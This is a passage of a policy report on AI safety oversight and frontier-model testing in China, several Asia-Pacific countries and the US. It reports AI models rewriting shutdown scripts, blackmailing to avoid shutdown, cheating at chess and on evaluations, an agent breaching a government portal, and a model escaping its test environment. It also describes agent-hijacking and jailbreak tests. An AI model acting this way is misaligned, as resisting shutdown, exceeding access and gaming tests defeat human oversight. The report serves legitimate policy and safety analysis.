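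The loss-of-control results were mixed. The model had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. But without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. The 40% figure is hard to interpret because the evaluators often saw the model recognise that it was in a test, particularly on the shutdown benchmark. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat the scenario as a game and do what seems to fit the story.

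Concordia AI also attacked the safeguards with jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest improvement in biology. DeepSeek publishes its model's weights without these guardrails, so the results without guardrails are the relevant ones for anyone who downloads the model.

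A second set of results had appeared a month earlier. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group found the model had stronger controls than earlier DeepSeek models but could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. The content standard would not have caught this, because it has no questions about shutdown scripts. Concordia AI's report also came out about three months after the August date in the model's name, so it could inform users and the next release but not the decision to release this model.

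Chinese companies still rarely publish safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis could match published results to only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had results by the day of launch. These figures may make the developers look more careless than they are, because companies may test privately and many of the models were probably small or minor versions that nobody would expect to be dangerous. Even so, outsiders have almost no published results to check when the models launch.

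### What companies have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, according to China Daily. As with the 2023 White House commitments, there is no penalty for breaking them.

DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published a policy on systemic risk. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, sets out the details. Before it releases a model's weights, the company will test the model without the guardrails that protect its own service. It looks at cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and places the model in one of three tiers for each:

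- **L1**, weaker than the best existing open-weight model: DeepSeek may release the weights after ordinary safety assessment.
- **L2**, at least as strong as the best open-weight model but weaker than the leading closed ones: the company also analyses how close the model is to its red lines, adds protections, and needs approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3**, as strong as the leading closed models or stronger: DeepSeek may release the weights only if it finds a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee must approve.

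Concordia AI's findings would have put V4 Pro 0813 in L1. The tiers are partly sensible, because a model weaker than one already available adds little danger. But the standard depends on which models rivals have released. If a rival publishes the weights of a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's own teams and includes outside experts only when it thinks they are needed. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

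Other Chinese developers have also become more cautious. In autumn 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China covered a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and restrictions on using the Kimi models for cyberattacks. The government introduced export controls on AI in the same period, but according to the newsletter, these were unlikely to end open-weight releases.

### The law by December 2026

The revised Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 with a new article on AI, the first in a Chinese network security statute of that rank. The article commits the state to support AI research and computing, improve ethics rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It does not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities or report the results, but it gives regulators a firmer basis for writing rules that do.

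China still has no general AI law. In March 2026 the legislature promised only more research on legislation, and AI Safety in China did not expect a comprehensive law soon. In November, however, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission announced that work on a basic, comprehensive law would speed up, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin. Legal scholars have produced competing drafts. A group at Nanjing University wants a short law of principles that leaves the details to later regulations. Others have included extreme risks in their proposals. A short law could pass sooner, but if it left frontier testing to later regulations, it might be years before developers had a clear duty to test.

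### Is there already a gate?

Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues in its headline that China already has a way to control AI releases. China's regulator, the CAC, has the legal power to keep an AI service off the market, and companies are used to waiting for its permission. The CAC could add questions about weapons or cyberattacks by revising a standard, without a new law. The British government has promised a law on the most powerful models but still has no comparable power.

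The table applies the seven questions to the filing system and to Chinese frontier testing.

| Question | Filing with the CAC | Frontier-risk testing |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | Public services that could influence opinion | Models that developers submit, and open-weight models |
| Who tests? | The company, then provincial officials | CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory, Concordia AI and others |
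| By what right of access? | Legal duty | Consent, or published weights |
| When? | Before launch | Often after release |
| With what consequence? | No launch without acceptance | A certificate or publicity |
| Who sees the result? | The CAC; the public sees a list of services | The public, if the tester publishes |
| With what money and deadline? | The company pays for its own assessment | State budgets or developers' fees; no legal deadline |

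The CAC's filing procedure is much stronger than China's plans in everything except what it tests for. It screens for political content, discrimination, privacy violations and similar harms, and a model could pass while giving an expert attacker real help. A company can also use a dangerous model internally without filing it, as it can under the European AI Act. Because the Measures regulate services, they arguably do not cover developers that only publish weights for others to download, which is how many of China's best models reach the rest of the world.

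The view that China leaves severe risks to voluntary practice is therefore the more accurate one for now. The political tests still matter, because Chinese companies have had to build teams, filters and test sets to pass them, and some of that work also helps models refuse questions about weapons. The benefit has limits, since a filter that blocks forbidden questions does not stop a model from rewriting its own shutdown script. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported in its quarterly monitoring that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

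The CAC could make its filing and security assessment a real check on frontier models by requiring capability tests, with the guardrails off, for the few most capable ones and by extending the requirement to published weights. It would need to borrow testers from CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory. It would also have to accept that some open releases would be delayed or not happen, which is awkward for a government that promotes open models as one of its main strengths.

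## Plans in Japan, South Korea, India and Australia, 2025 to 2026

Most of the frontier models used in Japan, South Korea, India and Australia come from American or Chinese companies. The four governments published AI plans or guidelines between November 2025 and July 2026, and each had to decide how to supervise systems built mostly abroad. By December 2026, only South Korea had a law that puts safety duties on the developers of frontier models. Australia promised one in November 2026, eleven months after its national plan set aside a similar idea.

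### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The law carries no monetary penalties (White & Case, *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*), and its main purpose is to encourage research and use. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include both a translation app and a frontier model (English version: Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology*, 2025). The law has no separate category for the most powerful systems.

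Article 16 contains the government's main oversight powers. Officials collect information about AI, analyse cases in which improper use has harmed people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice or take "other necessary measures". Under Article 7, businesses that develop or use AI products "must cooperate" with the government's measures, while universities and research institutes need only try to. The Act doesn't define cooperation, so a developer could argue that it needn't let officials test a model before release, and officials couldn't fine it for refusing.

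Guidance without penalties may work better in Japan than elsewhere, because Japanese companies often follow informal advice from the ministries that regulate them. An American developer with a small office in Tokyo has less reason to do so, and American developers make many of the most advanced models.

The Act also set up an AI headquarters in the Cabinet, chaired by the prime minister, with every other minister as a member. The headquarters can ask public bodies for documents and, where it sees a particular need, ask anyone else for help, but a company that refuses faces no penalty. AI policy therefore has more political weight in Japan than in the United States, where CAISI is part of NIST.

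### Two Japanese plans in seven months

Article 18 requires the Japanese government to adopt a basic plan for AI. The cabinet approved the first, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December 2025. A draft had promised to double the staff of the country's AI safety body, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

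A second plan followed in July 2026 because ministers thought AI agents had changed the situation. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), from the Cabinet Office, raises concerns about chains of malfunctions that cause large failures, unclear responsibility when an agent does harm, and agents that find a security flaw, plan an attack and carry it out by themselves. Ministers still want Japan to be "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

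In the second plan, the government promises to "fundamentally strengthen" Japan's AI Safety Institute. The institute is to evaluate the most capable frontier models for threats to national security, including their cyber abilities, and to collect and share information about vulnerabilities and incidents. The government will recruit more technical staff, improve testing facilities, and create a way for test results to feed into laws, guidelines and the work of ministries. Most national plans leave out this last step, without which an institute's findings can go unused.

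Japan's Cabinet Office leads this work, with partners that include the communications and industry ministries. The passage on the institute gives no budget, staff numbers or deadline, and it doesn't explain how the institute will get access to unreleased models. Much like the frontier-testing section of the US plan, it is clear about who will do the testing and fairly clear about which dangers to test for, but it gives the tester no right of access.

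Japan's ministers promised to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act as frontier models improve, which could lead to stronger powers. The AI headquarters will collect information on incidents, technical trends and test results, and use it to encourage ministries to review their own rules "voluntarily". It is odd to make this voluntary when all the ministers sit in the headquarters.

The government also plans to use frontier models to search its most important computer systems for flaws before attackers find them. This would make Japan a customer of the companies whose models its institute evaluates. The cabinet warns more generally against "excessive dependence" on any one country or company. Its remedy is mostly to build AI for particular industries and for robots, and to become hard to replace as a supplier of chips, equipment and materials. If this worked, Japan might be able to bargain for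 better access to foreign models, though the plan doesn't propose doing so.

### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" uses such as medical care, the safety of high-performance models, and transparency about generative AI. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials described the legal safety duties for frontier AI as a world first. That is true only among national governments, since the EU's duties for the most capable models began in August 2025 and California's law took effect three weeks before South Korea's.

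Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of high-performance models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT on how they have done so. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that these duties are separate from the rules on high-impact uses, so a single system can fall under both.

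South Korea's legislators left the compute threshold to a decree. The draft decree set it at 10^26 training operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). This is ten times the EU's threshold and the same as California's. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry decided in December 2025 to finalise the decree largely as drafted.

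The Act also created a legal basis for an AI Safety Research Institute to evaluate the safety of AI. But under Article 32, developers must do their own assessments and report on them. The institute is useful here mainly because the ministry needs someone who can judge the quality of these reports. It also brings foreign research to Korean readers. Its director, Myuhng-Ju Kim, announced a forthcoming Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report at an event described by KDI, a Korean research institute.

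### A year without fines

According to Park (2026), the largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.004% of revenue. The ministry can fine a company for refusing an inspection, ignoring an order to correct a violation, or failing to appoint a representative in Korea where the law requires one. It can also order a suspension, which would cost a developer much more than the fine, but a company that ignored the suspension would still face a fine of at most 30 million won.

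Even these fines are on hold. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. According to the International Trade Administration, an American agency that advises exporters, the ministry will also generally put off investigations during that time, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

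Putting off investigations weakens oversight more than putting off fines does. A regulator can learn a lot from an inspection that ends without a penalty, especially in the first year of a law, when neither side is sure what compliance looks like. The exception is also badly suited to frontier models. Assessments of these models are meant to find a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, but under this policy the ministry would usually investigate only after the damage.

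IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the government deliberately weakened the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It cites ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government renamed the main oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, which suggests more interest in growth.

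The ministry's approach is partly defensible. Yoo reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, so developers are already legally required to assess their models. It has also opened a help desk and published guidelines, including some on the safety of advanced AI, so companies that want to comply can prepare properly. How well the approach works will become clearer when the grace period ends, in January 2027 or later if the ministry extends it.

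The strategy committee adopted its national action plan on 25 February 2026. MLex's *South Korea council adopts final action plan to foster AI-led transformation* (2026) counts 326 recommendations under 99 tasks in 12 areas, all to be carried out over three years. The plan's main aim is to develop AI and spread its use. South Korea's safety duties are in the Act, so they would survive if a later government dropped the plan. The committee gained a legal basis in statute in January. According to Digital Today, it has held about 300 subcommittee meetings but only two plenary ones since its launch, so specialists do most of the work.

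### India's guidelines

India published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main programme for developing AI. According to Hill (2025), they aim to encourage responsible adoption. The guidelines advise against a new AI law for now and rely on existing laws, such as those on information technology and personal data, and on voluntary measures by companies.

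Under the guidelines, an AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. The AI Safety Institute, which works through a network of universities and other research bodies, would test systems and do safety research. The guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents.

This structure is reasonable for a country with many regulators and few specialists in frontier models, since each regulator can consult the same experts. But none of the three bodies would gain the power to demand a model or test result from a developer. The incident database has a similar weakness, because hospitals, banks and the public can report harm they notice, but only the developer knows when a model misbehaves in an internal test.

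### The guardrails Australia set aside

In 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing and human control. The government's National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025, did not adopt them. *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) said the government had given business what it wanted. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called the decision a major reversal.

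The Australian government wanted existing laws to remain the foundation of AI regulation. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists laws on consumer protection, online safety, privacy and medical devices. Each regulator would deal with AI in its own field and report any gaps in the law to a new AI Safety Institute. Ministers promised that they would "not hesitate to intervene" if the country needed more regulation.

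Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, defended this approach in a mid-2026 speech as "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors" (Charlton, in *AI Safety Forum*). His argument is good when applied to a diagnostic tool or a chatbot for children, because the medical or online safety regulator knows which harms to look for. It is much weaker for frontier models, because no sector's regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that can break into computers, and by the time the model causes harm in one sector, it is already available in all of them.

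Charlton described these dangers at length, including a model that cheated at chess by altering the game's files and another that used blackmail in a simulation to avoid being shut down. He compared AI to aircraft, which must have a certificate of airworthiness to fly, but the plan he was defending includes no equivalent certificate for AI.

### A small institute

*Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sets out the government's plan for the institute as a branch of the department with four teams. One watches for emerging risks, one tests advanced models, one advises agencies, and one manages relations with regulators. The document, released under freedom of information law, says the institute "has no statutory powers" and does not enforce any law.

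Its budget is A$29.8 million over four years, followed by A$7.9 million a year. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, reports that it received only A$3.5 million in its first financial year, and puts the British institute's budget at A$120 million a year and the Canadian one's at A$50 million over five years. That comes to:

- Australia: 29.8 ÷ 4 ≈ A$7.5 million a year
- Canada: 50 ÷ 5 = A$10 million a year
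- Britain: A$120 million a year

Australia spends about a sixteenth as much as Britain and spreads the money across four teams. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, told senators that the institute would "get stronger and better over time". The institute can save money by using methods that others have developed, but computing power and specialist staff cost a small institute much the same as a large one.

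Australia's AI Safety Institute has recruited well for its size. Kate Conroy, who previously led the air force's work on AI, runs it, and Professor Paul Salmon leads its research on safety science. Charlton said that other staff have worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, and that the institute began testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. It has memorandums of understanding with frontier laboratories, so its access to their models depends on agreement, as the UK institute's does.

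Two of its research projects concern problems that a test of a single model would miss. It is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to study what happens when AI agents from many companies interact. A false statement or malicious instruction could pass from one agent to the next even if every company had followed the rules. It is also working with CSIRO, the national science agency, and British partners to look for ways for people to check the work of systems more capable than they are.

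### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. The Associated Press article *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the company apologised for the breach and its slow response. The information the agent took has since become public, and it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

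The damage seems to have been small, but the three-month delay exposed a serious gap in the plan. Australia had a working institute, agreements with laboratories and laws on privacy and online safety, but its government learned of the incident only when the company chose to report it. More testing would not necessarily have helped, because a test can show that a model is able to break into a website, but someone still has to tell the government when it has done so.

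The Australian government had already begun to rely less on existing laws. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that in July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese created an Office of AI in his department to draft national standards. Those standards were about data centres and payment for artists, and had little to do with dangerous capabilities.

After the breach, Albanese commissioned a rapid review, and on 10 November he accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that conflicts with what the developer intended. Another was to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

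Albanese also announced a new regulator and six duties for frontier developers that want to operate in Australia. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists them:

- secure their models at every stage, from development to use
- look for serious risks and deal with them
- let independent evaluators test their models
- tell the government quickly about major incidents
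- make their safety frameworks public
- keep up with changes in the standards

These duties would be the strongest in any of the four countries. Independent evaluation matters most, since South Korea leaves assessment to the developer. But the announcement is only a promise so far. The government hasn't set the size of the penalties, and it defines frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge. It also hasn't decided whether evaluation must come before release or what happens if a model does badly.

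The timing is uncertain too. Mills expects a bill in early 2027, while EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government has set no date. The standards on data centres and copyright that Albanese announced in July were targeted for early 2027, but it is unclear whether the safety duties will be ready to accompany them.

### The four compared

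South Korea defines most clearly which systems it covers, because a developer can calculate whether its model has passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Japan and Australia refer to the most capable frontier models without setting a threshold, and India's guidelines don't set one either. South Korea is also the only one of the four with legal power to get information from an unwilling developer. Its ministry can inspect a company and fine it for refusing, but has mostly agreed not to use these powers for now. The institutes in Japan, India and Australia need a developer's consent to examine a model unless its weights are public.

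None of the four governments requires anyone to test a model before its release. If a test finds a problem, South Korea can order changes or a suspension. The other three can only give advice, though Japan has planned how results should reach the ministries that might act on them. In South Korea, developers send their reports to a ministry. The public would learn more under Australia's proposal, which would make companies publish their frameworks.

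Australia discloses the most about its funding, which is small. Japan clearly names the ministries responsible for each task, but its passages on testing give no funding amounts or dates. The most definite date in the four systems is the first anniversary of the Korean Act, when the ministry may begin to enforce it.

### Overseeing models built elsewhere

A country that builds few frontier models can set conditions for selling them to its own people, but it cannot stop an American or Chinese company from training one and has little chance of seeing what the company uses internally. South Korea applies its duties to foreign companies and requires some of them to appoint a local representative. Australia plans to apply its standards to every frontier company that wants to operate there.

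Australia is a small market, and developers have already delayed or withheld some releases in Britain and the EU. If Australia demanded a separate set of tests, developers might launch there last or not at all. Australians would then wait longer for tools they need, including those that find software flaws.

The risk is much smaller if a country asks developers for documents they already produce. A company that sells in Europe and California already has to write a safety framework and report serious incidents. Sending the same documents to the Australian or Korean government would take little extra work, and officials there would learn about dangers directly instead of from the news. Korea also helps by using the same compute threshold as California, so a developer can do one calculation for both.

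Incident reporting is probably the most valuable duty for a country like Australia to impose. The Medicare breach harmed an Australian system, and an American regulator would have had no particular reason to tell Australia about it. Reporting also requires fewer specialists than testing, though the government still needs someone who can understand the reports.

Countries work together on testing mainly because it is harder to do alone. Australia, Japan and South Korea belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members dropped "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had already done. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists joint exercises on methods for testing foundation models, on how AI works in different languages, and on agents that might leak data, commit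 fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

In the language exercise, which Singapore led, the institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated several thousand prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who spoke each language checked its grades. The models' safeguards were less effective in some languages and against some kinds of harm. The grader was also less reliable in some languages, so an institute that used it without human checks could get the wrong result.

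A smaller country can do this work better than Britain or the United States. A laboratory in California may not notice that its model refuses a request in English but answers it in Korean, and Korean testers can find this out without any special access. The developer has a reason to cooperate because the finding is useful to it too. However, the two models were already public, so the exercise could not have affected a decision to release them. It also measured how well safeguards work rather than the most dangerous things a model can do.

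Smaller institutes depend heavily on Britain for work on dangerous capabilities. In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share methods, expertise and information about risks. Charlton expects the lessons of the British institute's first years to "flow directly into ours". This should save Australia a lot of time and money, but the agreements don't give it access to the unreleased models that British testers see. Developers share those models with Britain by agreement and would have to agree to share them more widely.

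An institute's problems can also affect the partners that depend on it. When the UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in August 2026, an institute with A$7.5 million a year could hardly have taken them over.

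## How the US plan's testing and research measures were carried out, 2025 to 2026

The US plan gave most of its testing work to one small centre in the Commerce Department. By November 2026 the centre had published detailed assessments of Chinese models and arranged early access to models from five American companies. It had also lost two directors in four months, and the administration had asked its officials to report informally to the White House. The plan's other safety measures have mostly produced drafts, workshops and voluntary guidance.

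### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, the month before the plan came out. It stayed inside NIST. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He thought legislators now had to give the centre enough money and authority.

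The centre still has no statute of its own, although AI evaluation has support from both parties in Congress. In December 2024, a House task force led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu included better AI evaluations among its 89 recommendations, according to a hearing paper from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate, under which evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This is a reasonable way to use a small budget, because a tester can show fairly directly whether a model can break into a computer, while it is harder to show in advance that a model might deceive its developer. The words "such as" leave room for tests of deception, but the mandate mentions "covert,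 malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems.

The centre is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This diplomatic role is hard to reconcile with neutral testing. If the centre found a serious danger in an American model, it would be giving evidence to the foreign regulators it is meant to hold back.

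The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By mid-October, CAISI had taken its latest name, CAISSI.

### Money and directors

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That is less than the roughly $15 million estimated by the think tank IFP, which was itself well below what IFP thought basic evaluations would cost.

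ABC News describes the centre as "tiny" and reports that people have left. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

CAISI's leadership has been even less secure than its budget. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director and lost the job after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House intervened to remove him, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*.

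Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July. Arvind Raman then became acting director of the centre while remaining director of NIST. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

The plan had told agencies to "prioritize" recruiting leading AI researchers, and Burns fit that description. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Britain's institute has hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but a researcher at one of those companies might now hesitate to take a job at the American centre.

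### The evaluation of DeepSeek

Ten weeks after the plan came out, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and others were private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best while performing about as well.

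CAISI tested security in two ways. The first test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent carries them out. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In the second test, CAISI used a common jailbreak, and DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

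Hijacking mainly endangers the business that uses the agent, so a company choosing a model for its own staff has more reason to worry about hijacking than jailbreaking. A government worried about bioweapons should care more about jailbreaking, because it endangers whoever the malicious user wants to harm.

For the censorship test, CAISI measured how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. This finding is harder to use than the jailbreak result because the announcement gives a ratio without the two rates, and four times a very low rate might hardly matter to most users. The hijacking result is also reported only as a ratio.

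Lutnick credited the plan for the evaluation and said the results showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests found serious faults in three models from one company, but they could not show whether other Chinese models had the same faults or whether later ones would.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI went on to test other Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable from a Chinese company when it was released in November 2025. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine public benchmarks and a private one, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, gives more detail on its method and scores than the DeepSeek announcement.

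CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
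| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Capture-the-flag hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Turning a known browser flaw into an attack (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics test no longer distinguishes between the models, but PortBench does. PortBench is also the only benchmark in the table that CAISI keeps private, so developers are unlikely to have trained their models on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software benchmark. Buyers would have had trouble checking Z.ai's claim without an outside tester.

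To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from the study of human exams. It estimates the ability of each model, θ, and the difficulty of each task, δ. The probability that the model succeeds is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success are therefore e^(θ − δ). CAISI scales its charts so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds by 10. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. A model 200 points higher would have odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance.

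CAISI calculated a separate score for cyber tasks because a model may be strong in mathematics and weak at hacking, which an overall score would not show. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber ability, it was about level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. This agrees well with the British institute's estimate of 4 to 7 months, though CAISI ran its tests on that institute's software, so the two estimates may share some weaknesses.

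All of these capability scores may be too low. On PortBench and the hacking challenges, each model could use up to 1 million "weighted" tokens, a count that gives little weight to text the model reads. British testers found that some cyber abilities appeared only after a model had used tens of millions of ordinary tokens. The two counts aren't directly comparable, but CAISI's limit looks modest.

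CAISI also left each model's refusal training in place, although it switched off the separate filters around the American models. Because GLM-5.2's weights can be downloaded, CAISI could have removed that model's refusals itself, as an attacker can, and measured what the model does without them.

### How secure was GLM-5.2?

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than people might have expected from the DeepSeek results. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. The second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

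So Chinese models don't always have weak security. Lutnick's general warning about foreign AI was already overstated in 2025, and by July 2026 his department had evidence against part of it.

In CAISI's misuse tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, and public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building an attack step by step without an obviously malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so this result measures only the model's willingness to help.

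The comparison with American models is also a little uneven, because CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on, as the public uses them, and GLM-5.2 without any added filters. The GLM-5.2 test fairly represents what happens when someone runs the weights on their own computers, but Z.ai's own service might refuse more requests.

### Agents that cheat

A low token budget makes a model look weaker than it is, while cheating makes it look stronger. An agent cheats on a test when it gets the score without using the skill being tested, for instance by finding a published solution online. The centre's research post "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations" discusses this problem. Private benchmarks such as PortBench help because there is no published solution to find.

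An agent that looks for shortcuts can also be dangerous in itself. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly assessed Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. The following month it reportedly escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) quotes the researcher who reported the escape as calling the model "very good at following a goal by any means necessary". Such a model may cheat on a test and leave the test environment for the same reason, because both are quick ways to reach its goal.

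### Chinese models in American companies

American companies use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk in a published report. They cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. They warn that removing the Chinese models later would take companies years.

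CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack, which is a good reason to keep them away from a power company's systems. The case for keeping GLM-5.2 away is less obvious, since the public attacks in CAISI's assessment all failed. A backdoor would worry a power company most, and the GLM-5.2 assessment does not include a search for one, although CAISI was supposed to look for backdoors under the plan.

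A ban would do little about misuse, because a criminal who wants help with an attack can download the weights whether or not Airbnb uses them. Z.ai accepts that its models are becoming dangerous in this way. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

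It is also unclear what the government does with the centre's findings. The Wilson Center found no public evidence that agencies were using them to decide what to buy or how to protect critical infrastructure.

### Early access to American models

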